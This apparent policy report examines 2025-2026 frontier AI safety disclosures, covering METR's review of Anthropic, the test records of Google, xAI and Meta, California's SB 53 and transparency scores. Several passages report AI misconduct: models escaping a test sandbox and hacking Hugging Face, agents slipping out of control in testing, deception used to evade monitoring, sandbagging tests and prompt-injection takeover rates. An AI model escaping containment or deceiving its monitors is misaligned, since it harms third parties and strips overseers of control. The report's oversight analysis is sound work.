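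Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that claim on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It was much less impressed by the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

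METR's second criticism concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had considered this question in the Mythos Preview card. Its measure of its models' overall ability had begun rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the trend was split. Staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Anthropic still concluded that human discoveries explained the faster progress, and that overall research had not reached twice its normal speed. It interviewed the people involved but could not publish the details, and said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

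In November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help probably accounted for most of the gain. It also found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. The April judgment covered a different period, so METR did not prove it wrong, but the two findings show how much such assessments can depend on evidence the public never sees. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

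Anthropic conceded part of the criticism. In the September card, it had already raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the hacking incidents. In its later analysis of those incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated such severe misalignment, and said it had added tests for the behavior. On 10 November, five days after METR's estimate, it wrote in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

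### What Anthropic asked of government

Anthropic began asking for government testing well before its models became this dangerous. In March 2025, its proposals for the AI Action Plan urged the White House to keep the US AI Safety Institute and build up the government's ability to test models for national-security risks. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not ask for relief from state laws in return. In June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years.

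Anthropic's first detailed proposal, in July 2025, was fairly modest. It would have required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and system cards, which Anthropic was already doing, but it would not have required outside testing of their models. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that favored it. The accusation has some basis, because a law that requires what one company already does adds little work for that company and more for its rivals. But Anthropic's support for such laws annoyed the administration, so it probably wasn't an attempt to win the administration's goodwill.

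In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing. Such a law would go beyond the old reporting duty and bind Anthropic more tightly than the 2025 proposal. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise in February and had just held back its Mythos model, both voluntarily.

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its later reviews, but it did so voluntarily and decided what the public could read. A law requiring such testing would have to cover redactions as well as access. Otherwise, a company could admit every tester the law required and still keep the most important findings private.

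## Google, xAI and Meta, which had no announced US testing agreement at the revocation

The revocation on 20 January 2025 ended the reporting duty for Google, xAI and Meta as well as for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, xAI and Meta had not announced access agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, so they can serve as a comparison group. If working relations with government testers kept OpenAI and Anthropic testing and publishing, the other three should have cut back more on both.

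Google, xAI and Meta had made many of the same promises as the companies with testing agreements. Google and Meta joined the White House pledge of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, joined only the Seoul commitments. By the end of 2025, all three had published policies on testing for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, out of the twenty that had by then accepted the Seoul commitments.

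Google, xAI and Meta differed in their dealings with governments before January 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, based in London, had worked with the UK AI Security Institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). There is no comparable public record for xAI or Meta. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so governments could test them after release without asking, but only Meta could give them access before release.

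### The release record

The table covers the three companies' main releases. "None named" means the company reported no government tester, but there may still have been an unannounced test.

| Release | Date | Government access before release | What the testers examined and reported | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | None; UK access came after release | – | 22 days late; detailed results on 28 April |
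| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | UK possible; US unclear | – | Same day |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected partners only | US, by Google's account | – | Safety report in October |
| Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October 2026, cyber defenders only | Unclear | – | Unclear |
| xAI: Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None named | – | None by July 2025 |
| xAI: Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | None named | – | Six weeks late |
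| xAI: Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | None named | – | Same day |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 | Early 2026 | Unclear | – | Dated 7 April 2026 |
| xAI: Grok 4.7 | 2026 | Unclear | – | Unclear |
| Meta: Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | None named | – | Same day, with little on dangerous abilities |
| Meta: Muse Spark | April 2026 | Unclear | – | Separate safety report; timing unclear |

The fourth column is empty because none of these releases has a publicly known finding from a government tester. OpenAI and Anthropic each have several such findings.

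### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro nine weeks after the revocation and described it as its most capable model so far, but published no safety results that day. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics thought this broke both the White House and the Seoul promises.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model and would publish a model card when it moved from limited trials to a full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had days earlier given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, which is hard to reconcile with a limited trial.

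The eight-page card appeared on 16 April, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results on specific dangers. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that the delay could mean either that Google had not finished testing the model before releasing it, or that it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to every Google user. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports the second explanation, because in it Google states that it will publish one detailed technical report per model family, once the whole family is generally available.

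Some evidence also suggests that outside testing was unfinished when the model was released. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the deepest access Google gave any outside tester was to a version labeled 05-06, for 6 May. The public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks by then. Google may well have completed its own tests in March, as Doshi said, while part of the outside work came later.

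In an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, accused Google on 29 August of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to set a fixed timetable for future safety reports and to define deployment as covering any model the public can use.

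Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after 25 March.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* bases its case on the wording of two commitments, and the case is stronger on the second. The first is a promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did this, and nothing published contradicts that, so PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of the promise. The second is a promise to explain how governments were involved in assessing risks, "if at all". This doesn't require a company to involve governments, but it does require an explanation. PauseAI seems to be right that Google broke this promise, since Google declined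 to answer when Fortune asked directly in April and did not answer until August.

There are reasons to doubt that the revocation caused these late and missing safety documents. The order's reporting duty never covered publication, and Google had already released Gemini 2.0 Flash without a model card in December 2024, while the order was in force. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, that model was first offered as an experimental release. OpenAI, which had an access agreement, published the safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after the February launch, the same delay as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

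### Google's later reports

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. The fuller *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which Google published the same month, covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

For each danger, Google considers how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help, then defines a Critical Capability Level, the minimum capability a model would need for that to happen. It also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. When a model crosses that threshold, Google assesses it more closely. If Google can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level, it adds stronger safeguards.

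Gemini 3 Pro crossed only the alert threshold for hacking. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from Google's older set but none of the 13 in a newer, harder set. In biology and chemistry, unnamed outside testers found that the model could save trained users time but gave users with less training little help and sometimes made them do worse. Other testers rated its potential for nuclear and radiological misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.

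In biology, Google's previous top model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. In September 2025 Google revised its framework to measure the extra harm a model would probably do in the real world, instead of mainly what the model can do. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert, although it scored notably better than Deep Think on a test of cloning procedures. Its score on virology troubleshooting was nearly the same as Deep Think's. Google argues that the revised measure tracks real danger more closely, which is plausible, and it kept its safeguards in place anyway. But because the framework and the model both changed, readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the different result.

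In the same revision, Google added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. No US law ever required either company to test for these risks, so their decisions presumably reflected different views of them.

Google still disclosed little about outside testing. Mowshowitz welcomed the prompt release of Gemini 3's model card but did not understand why Google withheld the testers' names, since named testers could at least confirm the basic facts. Three weeks later, in the post by Isaac and Larter, Google named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3, so it probably had no essential reason to keep the names secret. That post also announced a wider research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, under which Google would share models, data and ideas. It does not include the institute's findings on any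 Gemini model.

Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had three to five weeks, with safety filters switched off, and chose their own methods. Google paid them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's own staff then rated how severe the results were and wrote the reports. OpenAI's longest access period for GPT-5 was shorter, at two to three weeks, but most of its testers were publicly identified.

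Google launched Gemini 4 much more cautiously. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* adds that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would collect testers' feedback before a wide release. Google did much the same with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at the end of October. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reports that Carbon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading index, so Google was holding back a product that would have sold well. Anthropic had taken this approach earlier, with Mythos in April.

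Google published its account of Argon's safety on 13 October in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has more than 90 pages, compared with eight for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and another on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. Google concludes that AI is automating parts of its research but not significantly speeding up its research overall. Four weeks later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

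*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares the companies' safety documents, argues that these documents need a clearer public link between each claim and its evidence more than they need extra pages. A 90-page report that does not name its testers, for example, would still leave that link unclear.

Google's commitments in Europe, and not only goodwill, also help explain this improvement. Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, after the thin card and before the fuller reports. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or no evaluator is available. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google refers to its "systemic risk assessment", and "systemic risk" is the European law's term. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google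 undertakes to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", and by then the code required outside evaluation unless one of those exceptions applied.

### xAI's missing and late cards

xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after the revocation. Of all the models in this record, it is the one for which the loss of the reporting duty probably mattered most. Grok 3 was almost certainly above the order's computing threshold, and xAI published no safety results for it. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table from that July, lists detailed tests of AI research ability for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Grok 3 or for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

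OpenAI published its test results for GPT-4.5, but the government may have learned nothing about Grok 3. If the order had survived, Commerce would have learned something even from an xAI report without test results.

xAI's safety policy was also late. Seoul signatories had promised to publish one by the Paris summit of February 2025. xAI produced a draft that month that it said covered only future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took six.

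Grok 4 drew far more criticism. xAI launched it late on 9 July 2025 in a livestream in which Musk and his researchers showed it solving advanced mathematics and predicting the World Series winner (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). xAI released the model without a system card, and a week later it did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed.

Researchers at rival companies complained publicly, which is unusual. Futurism reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI contrasted xAI with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek, all of which publish cards. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier, but the facts behind both complaints were easy to check, and xAI did not dispute them.

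Five days after the launch, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The contract suggested that companies did not need to publish cards to win federal business.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch and the same day as the revised safety policy. So little attention did it get that TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had no safety report for Grok 4. The card divides risks into malicious use and loss of control, and mentions tests of hacking ability by a third party.

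xAI was prompt after that. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, the day that smaller model came out, and xAI reports in it that it tested for abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous knowledge before release. The card for Grok 4.1 was also on time. This improvement followed two months of bad press, but it also followed the start of the European duties on 2 August, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code. The press and the law both fit the timing. Nothing about the American order does.

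xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model answered almost no harmful chat requests, and only 1 or 2 percent when a user tried a jailbreak. A filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. To its credit, xAI also published much worse results for the model acting as an agent. The model broke the rules in 30 percent of a set of harmful multi-step tasks, and instructions hidden in the material it was reading took control of it in 33 percent of attempts.

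Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticized the lack of any data from xAI on its models' ability to do AI research, and found no procedure by which a bad test result would stop a release. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They had less information about xAI than about other companies because it did not answer the institute's 2026 survey.

xAI had answered the year before, telling the institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, before wide use inside the company, on a version with no trained refusals and no filters. If that is accurate, xAI gave its testers more time than Google or OpenAI did. But xAI did not name the testers, so nobody can ask them to confirm it. They could have included a government body, although xAI had no reason to hide that and some reason to advertise it.

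SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so disclosures about Grok can appear under either company's name. NIST still used the name xAI for the access agreement in May, and the Future of Life Institute still used it in July. Both names refer to the same developer, so counting them separately would overstate the number of companies in the group. It is unclear whether Grok 4.7, the latest model in the table, had a card at release or a government test before release.

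### Meta closes its models

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 with downloadable weights and a model card. Meta described its weapons and hacking tests in a few sentences and concluded that the models did not enable catastrophic harm, but it gave few results that a reader could check. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside safety testing before release.

Meta is the company with no announced testing arrangement, and that omission matters more for an open model than for a closed one. OpenAI could patch ChatGPT Agent within a day of hearing from CAISI because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. Meta cannot patch or recall a copy that someone has downloaded, so a government finding is most useful to it before release.

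Meta then moved away from open release. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that new safety concerns meant the company would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first large model from its reorganized AI laboratory, without downloadable weights. Competition and cost probably mattered as much as safety in this shift, since rivals had been free to build on Llama.

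The change made Meta's disclosure more like that of the other companies. Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report on Muse Spark and a safety policy that explains in more detail than before how a model could cause harm. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted this progress, and also noted that Meta rewards outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. But they found no mechanism for auditing whether Meta follows its policy, and they listed Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had weakened promises to pause.

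Meta was not among the companies whose agreements NIST announced in May 2026, and it is unclear whether it has signed one since. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, which is true only if Meta doesn't count as one. Meta's latest model is closed, so CAISI can no longer download the weights and test them without an agreement.

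### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models in 2025, so OpenAI did much of the testing that Microsoft's products depended on. Microsoft signed both sets of promises and published its own safety policy, and its red team was one of the outside testers of GPT-5. The company has since put more effort into its own models, so its May 2026 access agreement is more useful than it would have been a year earlier.

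Amazon also signed both sets of promises and published a safety policy. It released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, in April 2025 and published tests of the model's dangerous abilities about ten weeks later. NIST did not name Amazon in May 2026, so Amazon, like Meta, was a large developer with no announced agreement.

### After the agreements of May 2026

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release. The day before, according to Tom's Hardware, reports had appeared that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. Negotiating three such agreements takes longer than a day, so the reports did not cause them. But the companies may have already known that a compulsory review was possible, and agreeing to voluntary testing would give them a good argument against it.

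So far the agreements have added very little to the public record. Google announced in September that the US government was getting early access to Argon. It had announced no such access for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the announcement did not name the agency or give any results. xAI published its Grok 4.20 card a month before its agreement, and no US test of a later Grok model is publicly known.

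Google's announcement can't be confidently credited to the May agreement either. By then, the US government had set up a separate voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models, and had shown with Anthropic in June that it was willing to interrupt a release. Google unveiled Argon the day after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Given this pressure over four months, Google might have offered early access to Argon even without the May agreement.

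### Why the groups are hard to compare

Among the main 2025 releases in the three company tables after the revocation, OpenAI and Anthropic reported a US government test for three of their eight (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1), while Google, xAI and Meta reported none for their six. This difference does not show that having an agreement helped, because Google, xAI and Meta had reported no US tests before January 2025 either, so their share could not have fallen.

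The companies also differed in ways unrelated to the reporting duty. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to sign testing agreements in 2024, and whatever made them willing probably also made them more likely to keep testing and publishing. Both make most of their money selling access to closed models, and Anthropic in particular markets itself on safety. Google already had a government tester in London and perhaps saw less need for another. Meta was giving its models away. xAI was less than two years old and had published no safety tests before the revocation, and its owner was advising the new President.

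Publication of safety reports allows a slightly better comparison, because every company's record could have improved or worsened. The agreements predict rather little about publication, since records in the first half of 2025 varied as much between the two companies with agreements as among the three without. Among those with agreements, Anthropic published its model cards on release day, while OpenAI published one report late and skipped another. Among those without, Meta published on release day, Google published late, and xAI published nothing.

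The revocation doesn't clearly explain the many lapses within six months of it, because two of the companies had started lapsing earlier. xAI had never published, and Google's lapses began with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google and xAI both improved that autumn, when the American duty was still gone and the European one had just taken effect.

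## California's SB 53 and disclosure scores across companies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, eight months after the federal reporting duty ended. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so many of the companies released from the federal duty came under a state one within a year. If legal requirements lead companies to disclose more, these companies should have published more about their testing once the law took effect, or shortly before, as they prepared for it. Outsiders can check this directly because SB 53, unlike the federal duty, requires companies to publish information.

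### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates matters for xAI, which might have been too small on its own but merged with the social network X in March 2025.

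A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but it must follow the framework it publishes. After making a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

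Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model no later than its release. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card with this information is enough. Giving a model to selected customers counts as a release unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before publishing its main safety account of the model. Whether that complied may depend on what else Google published at the launch and what the partners were doing with the model.

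SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside testers, but does not require them to use any. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties in its framework, and must state in each transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved. It does not have to name the evaluators or give any government access to a model. A California Assembly analysis of the July 2025 draft lists an amendment requiring third-party assessments, but the final law omits it. Outside testing can still become compulsory for a company that promises it in its own framework, at least until the company changes the framework.

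Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models inside the company, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these filings through a records request. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), there is little guidance on what the internal-use summaries should contain, so two companies could file very different amounts of detail.

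Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does, though, protect employees who report dangers and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

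### How it differs from the federal duty

| Matter | Federal reporting duty | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Same computing threshold, but most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Running tests | No requirement | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Test results | Red-team results, to Commerce in confidence | Summaries, to the public |
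| Outside testers | No requirement | The company must say how far it used them |
| Planned training and large computing clusters | Reported to Commerce | Not covered |
| Protection of model weights | Reported to Commerce | Described in the public framework |
| Use inside the company | No separate report | Risk summaries, to the state in confidence |
| Incidents | No separate report | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent |
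| Penalties | Possible under the Defense Production Act; none publicly known | Up to $1 million per violation |

Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 share a threshold, but their requirements overlap only partly. The order required companies to give the Commerce Department detailed test results and early notice of training. SB 53 requires companies to publish much more, but a company could train a very dangerous model without telling California until it used the model internally or released it. Compliance with SB 53 therefore cannot show whether companies would send a government their raw test results if a law required it again.

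Lawfare also points out that the law formalizes what developers such as Anthropic were already doing and compels transparency from those that lagged, such as xAI. Any effect should therefore be largest at xAI, fairly visible at Meta, and close to zero at Anthropic.

### The first year of enforcement

The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for hacking risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misaligned behavior that the framework required at that level.

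OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

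Because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, this dispute concerns a possible violation of state law rather than only a broken promise. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and designed the tests of whether it applied, and a court would have to disagree with the company on at least one of those points to find a violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires at minimum little more than adopting a plan and being honest about it.

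In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting rules. The legislature had written about this kind of event in the law, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider it reportable. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the event without being required to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

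In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor such models for serious incidents, which it defined as getting past another organization's security and exposing its confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. It would leave out an escape that harmed nobody else, which might be just as useful a warning. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and also be necessary. OpenAI itself raised the point about smaller companies in 2025, when it argued against state rules.

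California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. He sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It is unclear whether it also invokes SB 53. The two older laws let Bonta seek OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and court orders changing its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

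Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. No court has tested the claim, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. Still, one investigation backed by a subpoena seems to have produced more information than a year of required publication. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

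The fullest review of the law's first year is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which appeared six days before the lawsuit. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check what they say. By that standard, the public checks are unfinished. The report treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also calls for stronger evaluation capacity and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the filings, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

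### New York, Europe and doubts about state law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot have compelled any disclosure in 2025 or 2026, though it may have encouraged companies to prepare. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact such a law, and argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

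The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, five months before SB 53 did. The strictest apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Much of what they submit stays private. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice also accept a conditional duty to use outside evaluators, which goes further than anything in SB 53. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the law. The Commission's power to fine these developers was scheduled to start on 2 August 2026.

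Companies had some reason to doubt that the state requirements would last. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as an immediate target in Washington. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. A company that expected SB 53 to be overridden might have done the minimum in early 2026, so a weak response would not prove that lasting mandates have little effect.

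### Scores for many companies at once

Several research groups have scored companies on common criteria, so comparisons don't have to rely on a few well-known lapses. Each score measures something different, and none was designed to test the revocation's effects.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight pledges first made in July 2023, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 receiving zero. The federal rule had required companies to report these protections to the Commerce Department, so its removal may have closed the only official channel for that information. The testing pledge combines internal and external red-teaming, so the overall scores do not show how much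 testing outsiders did.

The study's main weakness here is that it gives each company only one score, with no earlier score for comparison. The scores also don't distinguish companies that did nothing from those that didn't disclose what they did, and withholding security details can be sensible. The pledges were also narrow, since those of the first seven signatories covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and companies meant to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues. A lawyer could argue that SB 53 has already released the companies from some of their pledges.

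Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, including training data, energy use, risk evaluations and the effects of a released model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers in October 2023, and their average was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 developers that agreed to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covered 13 companies, and the average fell to 40.

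That fall is weaker evidence of a retreat after the revocation than it appears, because both the sample and the questions changed. The 2024 edition included only companies willing to take part. The 2025 edition added some that had never been in the index, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. The other 11 companies average about 45 ((13 × 40 − 2 × 14) ÷ 11 = 44.7), so adding those two accounts for roughly five of the 18 points. Stanford's researchers also introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use.

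Most of the decline probably occurred outside safety testing. The 2025 edition finds that companies tend to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks, but are weaker on methods, on whether others could reproduce the results, and on third-party involvement, for which the index gives no single headline score. A company that stopped describing its training data because of copyright lawsuits would lose points without having changed its safety disclosures.

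The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the measure closest to testing. Institute staff collect public documents and survey answers, and a panel of independent experts grades each company. The latest edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives overall grades for the five main American developers in all four editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
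|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

All five grades rose in the first half of 2025, just after the revocation. OpenAI's lower grade in 2026 means little, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI's grade fell further, but the company had also stopped answering the survey.

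The index grades external testing as part of risk assessment, where it accounts for three of the six indicators: independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in that category, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. OpenAI led narrowly, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers.

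The index's main weakness is that its grades depend on expert judgment without fixed weights, so a different panel could grade the same evidence differently. Companies also get credit for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) welcomed the participation of five of the eight companies in the December 2025 survey as a gain for transparency. In 2026, five of nine companies answered.

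### More documents and weaker promises

The July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is the best evidence that the new duties changed what companies disclosed, since both sets of rules require these frameworks. But the index also found that companies had weakened their promises to pause dangerous development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

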